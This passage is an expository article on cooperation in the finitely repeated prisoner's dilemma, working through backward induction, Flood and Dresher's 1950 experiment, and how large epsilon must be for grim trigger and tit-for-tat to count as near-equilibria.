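# Near-equilibrium cooperation with a known last round: tit-for-tat, grim trigger and learned AI agents

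## Why does a known last round rule out cooperation in exact equilibrium?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Social scientists use it as a simple model of problems ranging from arms races to ecological damage. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised it at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Albert Tucker then added the story of two prisoners under pressure to confess (Holt and Roth, 2004, *The Nash equilibrium*).

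When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past behaviour, which may make cooperation worth sustaining. But if both players know which round is the last, standard theory rules out cooperation in every round, even the first of a hundred. People in experiments often cooperate anyway, and some simple cooperative strategies come very close to equilibrium.

### The game and its repetition

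In a single play, which game theorists call the stage game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The running example here uses these payoffs, in points:

| A player's own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R, mutual cooperation) | 0 (S, being exploited) |
| Defect | 5 (T, temptation) | 1 (P, mutual defection) |

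Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore a dominant move, meaning it is better than cooperation in either case. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as any other could, given the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Holt and Roth describe it as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all players announced theirs at the same moment. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

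The players now repeat the stage game N times. Both know N from the start, and each learns the other's move after every round. A strategy is now a complete plan that specifies a move for every history that might arise. In a five-round game, a player who reacts only to the other's past moves can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different situations, so there are 2³¹ such strategies, or slightly over two billion.

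We can score the repeated game by adding up the points or by averaging them over the N rounds. The choice doesn't affect exact equilibrium, because dividing every total by N doesn't change the ranking of strategies. It matters a good deal when we measure the size of a gain.

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for good. If both players use tit-for-tat, or both use grim trigger, they cooperate for all 100 rounds and score 300 points each. Neither pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because one player could cooperate for 99 rounds, defect in the hundredth and finish with 302. The other player would have no later round in which to retaliate.

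### Working back from the last round

Under backward induction, the standard way to solve a game with a known end, that last-round defection gives players a reason to defect from the start.

No move in round 100 can affect later play, so the players face the stage game once. Each defects, because defecting earns 2 extra points if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, whatever happened in the first 99 rounds.

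In round 99, both players can work out that they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, and that each will get 1 point there. The four possible payoffs over the two rounds are therefore 6, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Because every payoff rises by the same amount, defection still beats cooperation by 2 points if the other player cooperates and by 1 point if the other player defects. In round 98, the players can expect two more rounds of mutual defection, so the payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2, and defection wins by the same margins. The same reasoning applies to round 97 and every earlier round, back to round 1.

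*Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) treats this as a case of the chainstore paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A chain with shops in 20 markets would like to fight the first rival that enters, to deter rivals in the other 19. In the last market there is no one left to deter, so the chain will not fight there. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth market is pointless too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so the threat to fight is not credible even in the first.

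Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round has exactly one such equilibrium, and in it both players defect in every round.

### Why no other Nash equilibrium escapes

This argument does not cover every Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires strategies to be best responses only as the game actually unfolds, so they may contain threats that a player would not want to carry out. In some games with a known end, such threats sustain behaviour that backward induction excludes. Dall'Ara's *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* gives a two-round example. The stage game has a single equilibrium, which pays both players 0, yet player 1 accepts a loss of 1 in the first round because player 2 threatens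 to inflict a bigger loss in the second. Carrying out the threat would hurt player 2 as well, but player 2 never has to do it if player 1 gives way.

A threat of this kind cannot work in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects gets at least 1 point whatever the other does, and mutual defection already gives each player 1 point, so the other player cannot further punish someone who expects defection for the rest of the game.

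A short proof follows from this. Take any pair of strategies for the N-round game, and suppose somebody cooperates on the path of play, meaning the sequence of moves that the two strategies produce together. Since the game is finite, there is a last round, t, in which anybody cooperates. Let Ann be a player who cooperates in round t, and let Bob be the other player.

After round t both players defect, so Ann earns 1 point in each remaining round. She could do better by following her strategy until round t and defecting from then on. In round t she gains 2 points if Bob cooperates and 1 point if he defects. Her defection may change what Bob does in later rounds, but she still gets 1 point in each round where he defects, as before, and 5 in each round where he cooperates. The change therefore earns her at least 1 extra point in total, so her original strategy was not a best response and the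 pair was not a Nash equilibrium.

With general payoffs, Ann gains at least the smaller of T − R and P − S by defecting, and both are positive in any prisoner's dilemma. The argument also holds if players randomise. Round t is then the last round in which anybody cooperates with positive probability, and Ann switches to defection at a point where she might have cooperated. Dall'Ara's own proof, which works backward from the last round, covers this case. *notes for repeated games* gives a more general result from a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein. If every equilibrium of a stage game gives each player only the lowest payoff that the others can force on them, then every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game consists of a stage-game equilibrium in every round.

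The theorem determines the moves players make in equilibrium, but it does not fully determine their plans. Rasmusen gives the example of a player who defects until the other has cooperated ten times, and always cooperates after that. This plan is a best response to a player who always defects, because the condition for cooperating is never met.

Constant defection also does poorly against some opponents. Against grim trigger over 100 rounds, it earns 5 + 99 = 104 points, while cooperating until the last round earns 302. Defection is therefore not dominant in the repeated game, even though it is dominant in the stage game. Exact equilibrium rules out cooperation because it requires both players to give best responses at once. The best response to grim trigger is to cooperate until round 100 and then defect. Against a player who plans to do that, the best response is to defect from round 99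 on. Each change gives the other player a reason to defect one round earlier, and this step-by-step loss of cooperation is known as unravelling.

### Games without a known end

Ann's argument depends on a last round of cooperation, which an endless game may not have. Two players who use grim trigger there cooperate forever. A player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round.

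A game that ends at random works much the same way. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability q. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − q), so two grim-trigger players each expect 3/(1 − q) points. A player who defects at once gets 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, or 5 + q/(1 − q) in expectation. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − q) + q, that is, when q ≥ 1/2.

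In general, the condition is q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The comparison is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to defect now will have none later. Tit-for-tat requires a higher q, two thirds with these payoffs, because its punishment is milder. A defector can restore cooperation by being exploited for one round.

At q = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average, yet cooperation can occur in exact equilibrium. It cannot in a game of exactly a hundred rounds, or exactly a million. Whether some round must be the last matters more than how long the game is expected to run. Rasmusen therefore distinguishes a constant chance of ending from an uncertain end before some known latest date. With a latest date, the time that can remain shrinks to zero, so the backward argument applies again.

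An endless game allows cooperation in equilibrium but does not guarantee it. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, as are many mixtures of cooperation and defection, a result economists call the folk theorem. So the theory makes a sharp prediction when players know which round is last, but hardly any prediction when the game has no end.

### Flood's hundred rounds

An early experiment cast doubt on this prediction. In 1950, Dresher and Flood had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times for pennies. Flood reported the experiment in *Some Experimental Games*, a 1952 RAND memorandum published in a journal in 1958. Mutual cooperation paid half a cent to one player, whom Flood called Row, and one cent to the other, Column. Mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a cent.

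Equilibrium play would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents over the whole game, while full cooperation would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, according to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993). Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times (Stanford University, *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*). Row resented the smaller share and kept defecting, and Column retaliated and called Row a "stinker" in notes written during the game. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100, the last.

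Dresher and Flood took the result as evidence that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies. Nash, whose equilibrium concept they were testing, sent them a comment, which Roth reprints in full. He objected that the players had faced one long game, so the hundred rounds could not count as separate tests. He agreed that constant defection was the only exact equilibrium of the long game. Friedman and Oprea (2012) write in *A Continuous Dilemma* that he was apparently the first to point this out. But Nash added that a pair of strategies now called grim trigger was "very nearly at equilibrium", and would be an exact equilibrium if the game had an indeterminate end.

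Nash also thought that a hundred rounds were too many for players to reason all the way back from the end. He therefore expected them to behave roughly as they would in a game without a fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and perhaps a few probing defections along the way. The last 18 rounds fit this forecast well, but the earlier ones fit it less well, and Nash himself found it striking how inefficiently the two players had collected their rewards. One pair of players with unequal payoffs is too little evidence to settle the matter, and Dresher and Flood printed Nash's comment without changing their interpretation.

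If both players in their game used grim trigger, neither could gain more than 1 percent by changing strategy, which is consistent with Nash's "very nearly." Row could gain at most half a cent on a total of 50 cents, and Column at most one cent on a dollar.

### Almost an equilibrium

Game theorists have since given the phrase an exact meaning. A player's deviation gain is the most that the player could add to its payoff by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. A pair of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium if neither player's deviation gain exceeds a stated amount, epsilon (ε). Write U₁(s₁, s₂) for player 1's average payoff per round when player 1 uses strategy s₁ and player 2 uses s₂. The condition for player 1 is

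U₁(d, s₂) − U₁(s₁, s₂) ≤ ε for every strategy d,

and the same must hold for player 2. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. With ε = 2 even two players who cooperate unconditionally would qualify in the running example, so the label means little without a number attached. For two grim-trigger players over 100 rounds the number is 0.02, the difference between averages of 3.02 and 3.

The player who suffers the last-round defection does not do badly either. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) points out that under tit-for-tat, each player has already secured 99 × 3 = 297 points by the final round, nearly three times what constant defection yields.

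Near-equilibrium cooperation may not last among learned agents, which are programs that acquire their strategies through training. They include reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more points, and language models. Holt and Roth note that a Nash equilibrium can be read as a possible resting point of a process in which players keep adjusting to one another in search of better results. At an exact equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. At the epsilon-equilibrium in this example, an agent can still gain 2 points by switching, or 0.02 points a round. Learned agents may never discover so small an advantage. If they do, and both start to defect in round 100, either one can then gain the same 2 points by defecting in round 99 as well.

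## How large must epsilon be for grim trigger and tit-for-tat?

When two grim-trigger players meet in the 100-round example, either can gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, or 0.02 points a round. In general, epsilon must be at least (T − R)/N, the gain from one defection averaged over all N rounds. The same formula applies to tit-for-tat unless the temptation payoff T is very high. A player can then profit by defecting every other round, so epsilon must stay above a fixed amount however long the game lasts.

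These figures are averages over the N rounds, as in *notes for repeated games*. Roy Radner applied epsilon-equilibrium to repeated games in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. He found that firms competing for a fixed number of periods can collude for much of that time if each is satisfied with a payoff close to that of its best response.

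### Grim trigger

Suppose Bob uses grim trigger and Ann looks for the strategy that earns the most against him. If she never defects, she gets R in every round, or NR in total. Otherwise there is a first round, k, in which she defects. She has earned R in each of the k − 1 rounds before it, and she gets T in round k. Bob then defects in the remaining N − k rounds, where the most she can get is P each time, by defecting too. Her total is therefore at most

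(k − 1)R + T + (N − k)P.

Compared with NR, this is a change of

(T − R) − (N − k)(R − P).

Ann gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round. Randomising doesn't help her, because it gives her only an average of these totals.

In the running example, with 100 rounds, Ann gains 2 points if she first defects in round 100. She breaks even if she starts in round 99, loses 2 points if she starts in round 98, and loses 196 if she starts in round 1. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection in any prisoner's dilemma, so each round of waiting improves her result, and the last round is always the best time to defect. Her deviation gain is T − R in total, and

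smallest epsilon for grim trigger = (T − R)/N.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives:

| Rounds (N) | Total if both cooperate throughout | Best total against grim trigger | Smallest epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 300 | 302 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,002 | 0.002 |

The gain is 2 points in every row, and only the number of rounds we divide it by changes. We can also start from a given epsilon and ask how long the game must be. Two grim-trigger players are in epsilon-equilibrium if

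N ≥ (T − R)/ε.

An epsilon of 0.1 therefore needs 20 rounds, 0.01 needs 200 and 0.001 needs 2,000.

No other pair of strategies can sustain cooperation in every round with a smaller epsilon. If both players cooperate in round N, either can gain an extra T − R by defecting there, whatever the strategies prescribe elsewhere. The threat of punishment only deters earlier defection. Without that threat, as when Ann faces a player who cooperates unconditionally, she gains 2 points in each round by always defecting, so epsilon is 2 regardless of the number of rounds.

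A small epsilon also allows less cooperation, or none. Constant defection is an exact equilibrium, so it is an epsilon-equilibrium at any epsilon. In the 100-round game, it is also an epsilon-equilibrium at 0.02 for both players to plan to stop cooperating halfway through, because the most either can gain by defecting one round before the other is again 2 points.

### Payoffs that matter and payoffs that don't

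The payoff for being exploited, S, doesn't affect grim trigger's epsilon. The payoff for mutual defection, P, affects how much Ann loses by defecting early, but not how much she gains by defecting at the end.

Friedman and Oprea's experiment fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 10 and for being exploited at 0, then combined a temptation payoff of 14 or 18 with a mutual-defection payoff of 4 or 8. In the version with eight rounds, grim trigger requires an epsilon of 0.5 when temptation is 14 and 1 when it is 18, regardless of the mutual-defection payoff. But Friedman and Oprea expected cooperation to be harder when either payoff was higher, and several theories that include some noise or uncertainty about the other player predict the same. If those theories are right, two games with the same epsilon can produce different amounts of cooperation.

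If the players have different temptation payoffs, the pair's epsilon must be large enough for the player who gains more by defecting. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) gives a 20-round example in which mutual cooperation pays 10 and the temptation payoffs are 16 for one player and 11 for the other. Ignoring the example's discounting, the first player can gain 6 points by defecting in the last round, and the second can gain 1. The pair therefore needs an epsilon of 6/20, or 0.3, although 0.05 would be enough for the second player.

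Parilina and colleagues sum payoffs instead of averaging them, so without discounting, their smallest epsilon is T − R for a game of any length.

### Milder punishment

Their paper is mainly about a strategy more forgiving than grim trigger. Pisareva and Parilina had proposed a version for equal players in *Approximate equilibrium in a finitely repeated "Prisoner's dilemma"* (2024). After a first defection, both players defect for a set number of rounds and then return to cooperation. After a second defection, they defect until the game ends.

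The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from defecting. Each round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by R − P, so without discounting it must last at least (T − R)/(R − P) rounds. It must also end early enough that the exploited player prefers renewed cooperation to defecting immediately.

In the running example, (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so one round of punishment is enough. A defector gets 5 and then 1, for the same total of 6 points as two rounds of cooperation. In a 100-round game, the players can return to cooperation after a first defection in any round up to 97. If the first defection comes later, too few rounds remain, and they defect until the end.

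The smallest epsilon is still 2/N, because an early defection followed by one round of punishment gains nothing and a defection in round 100 gains 2 points. Near-equilibrium therefore doesn't require permanent punishment, at least with these payoffs.

### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat also punishes more mildly than grim trigger, and its punishment lasts only as long as the other player keeps defecting. Against a tit-for-tat player, Ann can defect for a while and return to cooperation, as many times as she likes, so we have to consider every such pattern to find her best response.

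Her payoff in any round depends only on her own move in that round and her own move in the round before, which Bob is now copying. She gets:

- R if she cooperates after cooperating
- T if she defects after cooperating
- P if she defects after defecting
- S if she cooperates after defecting

In round 1 Bob cooperates, as if she had cooperated before.

We can therefore divide any strategy of Ann's into stretches of mutual cooperation and blocks of defection. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, uses the same approach for the endless game, considering a player who defects for good, one who defects once and then cooperates again, and one who defects several times before cooperating again. Once Ann cooperates again, Bob cooperates in the next round regardless of her earlier defections, so we can value each block separately.

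Suppose a block contains m defections in a row by Ann. If she then cooperates again, the block also includes that round, in which Bob still defects.

| Block | Ann's payoffs in it | Change compared with cooperating | With 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m defections, then a return to cooperation | T, then P in m − 1 rounds, then S | (T + S − 2R) − (m − 1)(R − P) | 1 − 2m |
| m defections up to the end of the game | T, then P in m − 1 rounds | (T − R) − (m − 1)(R − P) | 4 − 2m |

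In the running example, if Ann defects once in the middle of the game, she gets 5 points and then 0, which is 1 less than the 6 she would get from two rounds of cooperation. If she defects twice before returning to cooperation, she gets 5 + 1 + 0 = 6 points instead of 9, a loss of 3. Longer blocks of defection lose more. Only a block that runs to the end of the game can gain anything, because she avoids the round of 0 points that comes with returning to cooperation. A final block of one defection gains 2 points, a block of two breaks even, and a block of three loses 2.

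The same reasoning holds whenever

2R ≥ T + S.

Under this condition, a player's payoff from two rounds of mutual cooperation is at least as high as from exploiting the other player once and being exploited once in return. Ann therefore can't gain by defecting for some rounds and then returning to cooperation, and her best response is to cooperate until the last round and defect there. Economics Network's *Lessons from the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an exercise for students, also gives this plan as the highest-scoring one against tit-for-tat. Ann gains T − R by deviating, so the smallest epsilon for tit-for-tat is (T − R)/N, the same as for grim trigger.

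This result is less obvious than the one for grim trigger, since a player who defects against tit-for-tat faces a much weaker punishment. But epsilon depends only on the best deviation, which is to defect in the last round, when neither strategy can punish. The strategies differ in how much a player loses by defecting earlier. If Ann defects in round 50 of 100 and then plays as well as she can, she loses 98 points against grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, the early defection loses her 1 point, and she can still gain 2 points by defecting in round 100, which leaves her better off than if she had cooperated in every round.

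### When taking turns pays

Many authors include the condition 2R > T + S in their definition of the prisoner's dilemma. Parilina and colleagues assume it, and Friedman and Oprea keep the temptation payoff below 20 to satisfy it. The ordering T > R > P > S does not guarantee this condition. For example, payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0 satisfy the ordering, but T + S is 7 and 2R is 6.

With these payoffs Ann gains 1 point each time she defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation, because she gets 7 + 0 in place of 3 + 3. She should do this as often as possible and also defect in the last round. Each pair of moves takes two rounds, and the last defection takes one. If N is even, one round is left over, and she does best to cooperate in it at the start. When T + S exceeds 2R, her largest total gain is

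(T − R) + ⌊(N − 1)/2⌋ × (T + S − 2R),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Longer blocks of defection use up more rounds and gain less, so they never improve on this plan.

In 100 rounds, Ann cooperates once for 3 points, defects and cooperates 49 times for 343 points, and then defects for 7. Her total is 353, compared with 300 for constant cooperation, and the average gain is 0.53. As N grows, the gain from the last round shrinks towards nothing in the average, but the gain from alternating does not. The smallest epsilon for tit-for-tat therefore tends to

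(T + S)/2 − R,

which is 0.5 here.

Ann cannot alternate against grim trigger, because Bob never cooperates again after her first defection. Her best deviation is still a single defection in the last round, and the smallest epsilon is 4/N.

| Rounds, with payoffs 7, 3, 1, 0 | Smallest epsilon for grim trigger | Smallest epsilon for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
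| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.503 |

If one player uses tit-for-tat and the other grim trigger, the pair's epsilon is the higher of the two figures, because the player facing tit-for-tat can gain by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

The deviation that makes epsilon large for Ann also benefits Bob. When she alternates, Bob defects in the rounds where she cooperates, so he also collects 7 points every other round. He finishes the 100 rounds with 346 points, 46 more than from constant cooperation. In this game, both players score more by alternating than by cooperating in every round, and this accounts for most of the gain from deviating.

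### The scale of the payoffs

The value of epsilon also depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the players' best responses, but it multiplies every deviation gain by ten. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the deviation gains.

Authors use several scales. Computer scientists often set the lowest payoff to 0 and the highest to 1. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) sets temptation to 1 and mutual defection to 0, which makes the payoff for being exploited negative. Friedman and Oprea set mutual cooperation to 10 and being exploited to 0. Converting the running example to each scale gives four descriptions of one game:

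| Scale | T, R, P, S | Smallest epsilon for grim trigger, 100 rounds | Rounds needed for an epsilon of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 40 |
| Lowest 0, highest 1 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.004 | 8 |
| Mutual defection 0, temptation 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Being exploited 0, mutual cooperation 10 | 16.67, 10, 3.33, 0 | 0.067 | 134 |

If two players are in epsilon-equilibrium at 0.05, they could therefore be playing at least 8 rounds or at least 134, depending on the scale used to measure epsilon. We can't judge how close they are to equilibrium without knowing that scale.

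Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, note that every game has an epsilon-equilibrium in which nobody randomises if epsilon is large enough. Their example is matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Every outcome is an epsilon-equilibrium if epsilon is at least 2, and none is if epsilon is smaller. The threshold is 2 because the losing player could go from losing 1 to winning 1 by switching sides, so it would be 20 if the stakes were ten times as high. In the running example, every pair of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium when epsilon is 5, because average payoffs always lie between 0 and 5.

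Expressing the gain as a percentage of the player's score makes it independent of the payoff unit, but the percentage still depends on where the payoff scale's zero is set. A gain of 2 points on a score of 300 is about 0.7 percent. If each player also received 10 points a round regardless of the moves, the score would be 1,300 and the same gain would be about 0.15 percent, though neither player's incentives would have changed.

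A ratio of two differences avoids both problems. We can divide the deviation gain by what the players earn from cooperating throughout instead of defecting throughout:

(T − R) / (N(R − P)).

In the 100-round example this is 2 points out of 200, or 1 percent, on all four scales.

### Reading epsilon as an error in the payoffs

Epsilon also measures how accurately an observer must know the payoffs to rule out a pair of strategies as a Nash equilibrium. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) proves that a pair of non-random strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original game's by at most ε/2.

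For two grim-trigger players over 100 rounds, ε/2 is an average of 0.01 points per round, or 1 point in total. Suppose we add 1 point to each player's total if both cooperate to the end, and subtract 1 point from the total of a player who deviates. Cooperating throughout and defecting only in round 100 then both give 301 points, so grim trigger is an exact equilibrium. An observer who might be wrong by 1 point in 300 about how the players value the outcomes therefore can't rule out that they are in an exact equilibrium.

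Changing only the defector's payoff requires the full 2 points. *Collusive Behaviour in Finite Repeated Games with Bonding* (Eswaran and Lewis, 1983) considers firms that pay a deposit at the start and forfeit it if they defect. Without interest or discounting, the smallest deposit that prevents a last-round defection is T − R.

### The least epsilon that allows any cooperation

Grim trigger has the smallest epsilon of any strategy that keeps both players cooperating in every round. Other strategies might allow some cooperation with a smaller epsilon, but the proof that exact equilibrium rules out cooperation also gives a lower limit on epsilon.

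In that proof, Ann cooperates in the last round in which anybody does, and she can add at least the smaller of T − R and P − S to her total by defecting from then on. Her average gain is at least that amount divided by N. For pure strategies, meaning strategies that do not randomise, it follows that

if Nε < T − R and Nε < P − S, no pure epsilon-equilibrium has any cooperation on its path.

In the running example, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so the limit is 1/N. With 100 rounds, an epsilon below 0.01 rules out any cooperative move by either player. With 1,000 rounds, the limit falls to 0.001. A longer game therefore allows cooperation at a smaller epsilon, but for any fixed number of rounds, a small enough positive epsilon still rules it out.

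Mailath and colleagues prove a more general result. In any finite game, if epsilon is small enough, the pure strategies that are within epsilon of a best response after every possible history are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. A finite game has finitely many pure strategies, so there is a smallest positive gain from deviating, and an epsilon below it rules out any such gain. Their proof shows that this threshold exists, and the argument about Ann gives its size for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

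The limit does not apply to strategies that randomise. Suppose both players always defect, except that each cooperates in the last round with a probability of 1 percent. Either could gain about 0.01 points in total by defecting for certain, which averages 0.0001 points a round over 100 rounds. For any positive epsilon, a small enough probability of cooperating keeps this gain below epsilon.

### A closing exchange

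In the 100-round example, no pure strategies allow cooperation if epsilon is below 0.01, and grim trigger requires an epsilon of 0.02. Strategies that end with the players taking turns cooperating while the other defects require only 0.01.

Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate through round 98. In round 99 Ann cooperates and Bob defects, and in round 100 Bob cooperates and Ann defects. If either player departs from this plan, the other defects for the rest of the game. Each player gets 98 × 3 + 5 + 0 = 299 points, 1 point less than they would get from full cooperation.

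We can check the possible deviations from the end backwards:

- **Round 100.** Bob is supposed to cooperate while Ann defects. He can gain 1 point by defecting. Ann is already defecting and cannot improve.
- **Round 99.** Ann is supposed to cooperate while Bob defects. If she defects, she gets 1 point now and 1 in round 100, instead of 0 and 5, so she loses 3 points. Bob is already defecting and does best to continue with the plan until round 100.
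- **Round 98.** A player who defects gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points in the last three rounds. The plan gives each player 8, so a defector loses 1 point.
- **Earlier rounds.** Each additional round of mutual defection costs a defector another 2 points.

The most a player can gain by deviating is Bob's 1 point in round 100. The smallest epsilon is therefore 0.01, which is half the value for grim trigger and exactly at the limit.

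This works because the last player to cooperate does so against a defector, and so loses P − S by not defecting instead of T − R. Whenever P − S is smaller than T − R, the same plan lowers the smallest epsilon to (P − S)/N. With general payoffs, a player who first defects in round N − 2 changes its total by (P − S) − (R − P), which is less than P − S, and earlier defections do worse. Ann would also lose by defecting in round N − 1, because she would give up T in the last round.

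If P − S is at least as large as T − R, the exchange has no advantage, and grim trigger already reaches the limit. This is true of the game that Mailath and colleagues use, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1 and both differences equal 1. Among Friedman and Oprea's four games, the exchange would lower epsilon only in the one with a temptation payoff of 18 and a mutual-defection payoff of 4. With eight rounds, it would lower epsilon from 1 to 0.5.

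In a 100-round game with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, the exchange reduces the required epsilon from 0.04 to 0.01. It also gives each player 301 points, 1 more than full cooperation.

The plan requires the players to agree on who will be exploited first, so two players following identical instructions could not carry it out unless something distinguished them. Two grim-trigger players need no such agreement.

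## Is a small average gain a small incentive?

In the running example, a player who defects against grim trigger in the last round gains 2 points, however long the game lasts. The average gain, (T − R)/N, looks small only because we divide those points by N. By round 100, a player can no longer change what it earned in the first 99 rounds. It can earn 3 points by cooperating or 5 by defecting, which is two thirds more.

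A small average gain can also add up to a large total. If we fix epsilon at 0.02 per round, a player may fall 2 points short of its best response over 100 rounds, and 200 points short over 10,000. Benoît and Krishna raise this objection to epsilon-equilibrium in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998).

### Radner's cartels

Radner used the idea to study firms whose managers don't optimise exactly. In the textbook account of perfect competition, managers take the market price as given, although each firm's output affects it slightly, so their decisions are only approximately optimal. Vienneau explains in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math* (2013) that Radner used epsilon-equilibrium to make this precise.

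In Radner's 1980 model, a fixed number of firms make the same product for a known number of periods. Each firm sets its output in every period after seeing every firm's past output, and the price depends on total output. The firms can act as a cartel by holding output down, but no contract binds them. Radner found that if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are epsilon-equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given number of periods. If there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

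The result depends on choosing epsilon before the length of the game. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) shows that, for any positive epsilon, every sufficiently long game in which a principal repeatedly employs an agent has an epsilon-equilibrium close to the cooperative arrangement. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if we first set epsilon at 0.001, we can then choose a game of 2,000 rounds, which is long enough for cooperation. But if we must first commit to 100 rounds, an epsilon of 0.001 rules out cooperation in pure strategies. We therefore can't use Radner's theorem to predict whether players will cooperate in a particular game unless we know how large a loss they tolerate.

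### Valuing a gain from the start or when it happens

Mailath and colleagues object that Radner values every deviation as of the start of the game, even one near the end. They compare two definitions for players who discount later payoffs. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff one round from now is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now.

Suppose a player considers changing strategy after t rounds, and the change would add G to its payoff, valued at that moment. Valued from the start of the game, the gain is δᵗG. The two definitions are:

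- **Ex ante perfect epsilon-equilibrium:** δᵗG ≤ ε for each player, after every history and for every alternative strategy.
- **Contemporaneous perfect epsilon-equilibrium:** G ≤ ε under the same conditions.

As in subgame perfect equilibrium, the condition must hold even after histories that the two strategies would never produce. A pair of strategies that meets the contemporaneous condition also meets the ex ante one, because δᵗ is never more than 1. The two definitions are the same if players don't discount, or if epsilon is zero. Both use discounted totals instead of averages, but discounting from the start makes a gain in the last round of a long game look small, much as dividing by N does.

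Mailath and colleagues illustrate the difference with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When both players use grim trigger, either player can gain 1 point by defecting in the last round. Defecting one round earlier gains 1 point and then loses 2δ, where δ is the discount factor, so neither that nor any earlier defection pays if δ is at least 1/2. At the start of an N-round game, the last-round gain is worth δᴺ⁻¹, which falls below 0.01 once the game has 91 rounds if δ is 0.95, or 460 rounds if δ is 0.99. Grim trigger therefore passes the ex ante test at any positive epsilon if the game is long enough.

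It fails the contemporaneous test at any epsilon below 1, however long the game. In the last round, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point whatever the other does, since 3 − 2 and 0 − (−1) are both 1. If epsilon is less than 1, both players must defect in that round after every history. By backward induction, they must also defect in every earlier round, so only constant defection passes.

This argument holds only for pure strategies. Suppose epsilon is 0.4, and two players who hardly discount future payoffs cooperate until the last round, when each cooperates with probability 0.4. If either defects earlier, both defect from then on. A player can gain 0.4 points by defecting for certain in the last round. Defecting one round earlier gains 1 point but gives up the 0.8 points expected from the last round. No deviation gains more than 0.4, so the pair passes the contemporaneous test while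 cooperating fully in every round but the last. The same construction works for any epsilon above one third.

Measuring gains by their value at the start of the game also makes impatient players look closer to equilibrium. Parilina and colleagues give a 20-round example in which mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 15. One player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.45. Either can gain 5 points by defecting in the last round, but at the start of the game those points are worth 0.675 to the patient player and about a millionth of a point to the impatient one. Yet the impatient player is harder to deter, because it takes at least three rounds of mutual defection to cancel its gain from an early defection, compared with one for the patient player. Under the contemporaneous definition, epsilon must be 5 for both.

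### Averaging over the remaining rounds

Radner also considered a measure between these two, which Mailath and colleagues describe in a footnote. A player deciding in a given round looks at its undiscounted average payoff from that round to the end, so only the rounds still to come dilute the gain.

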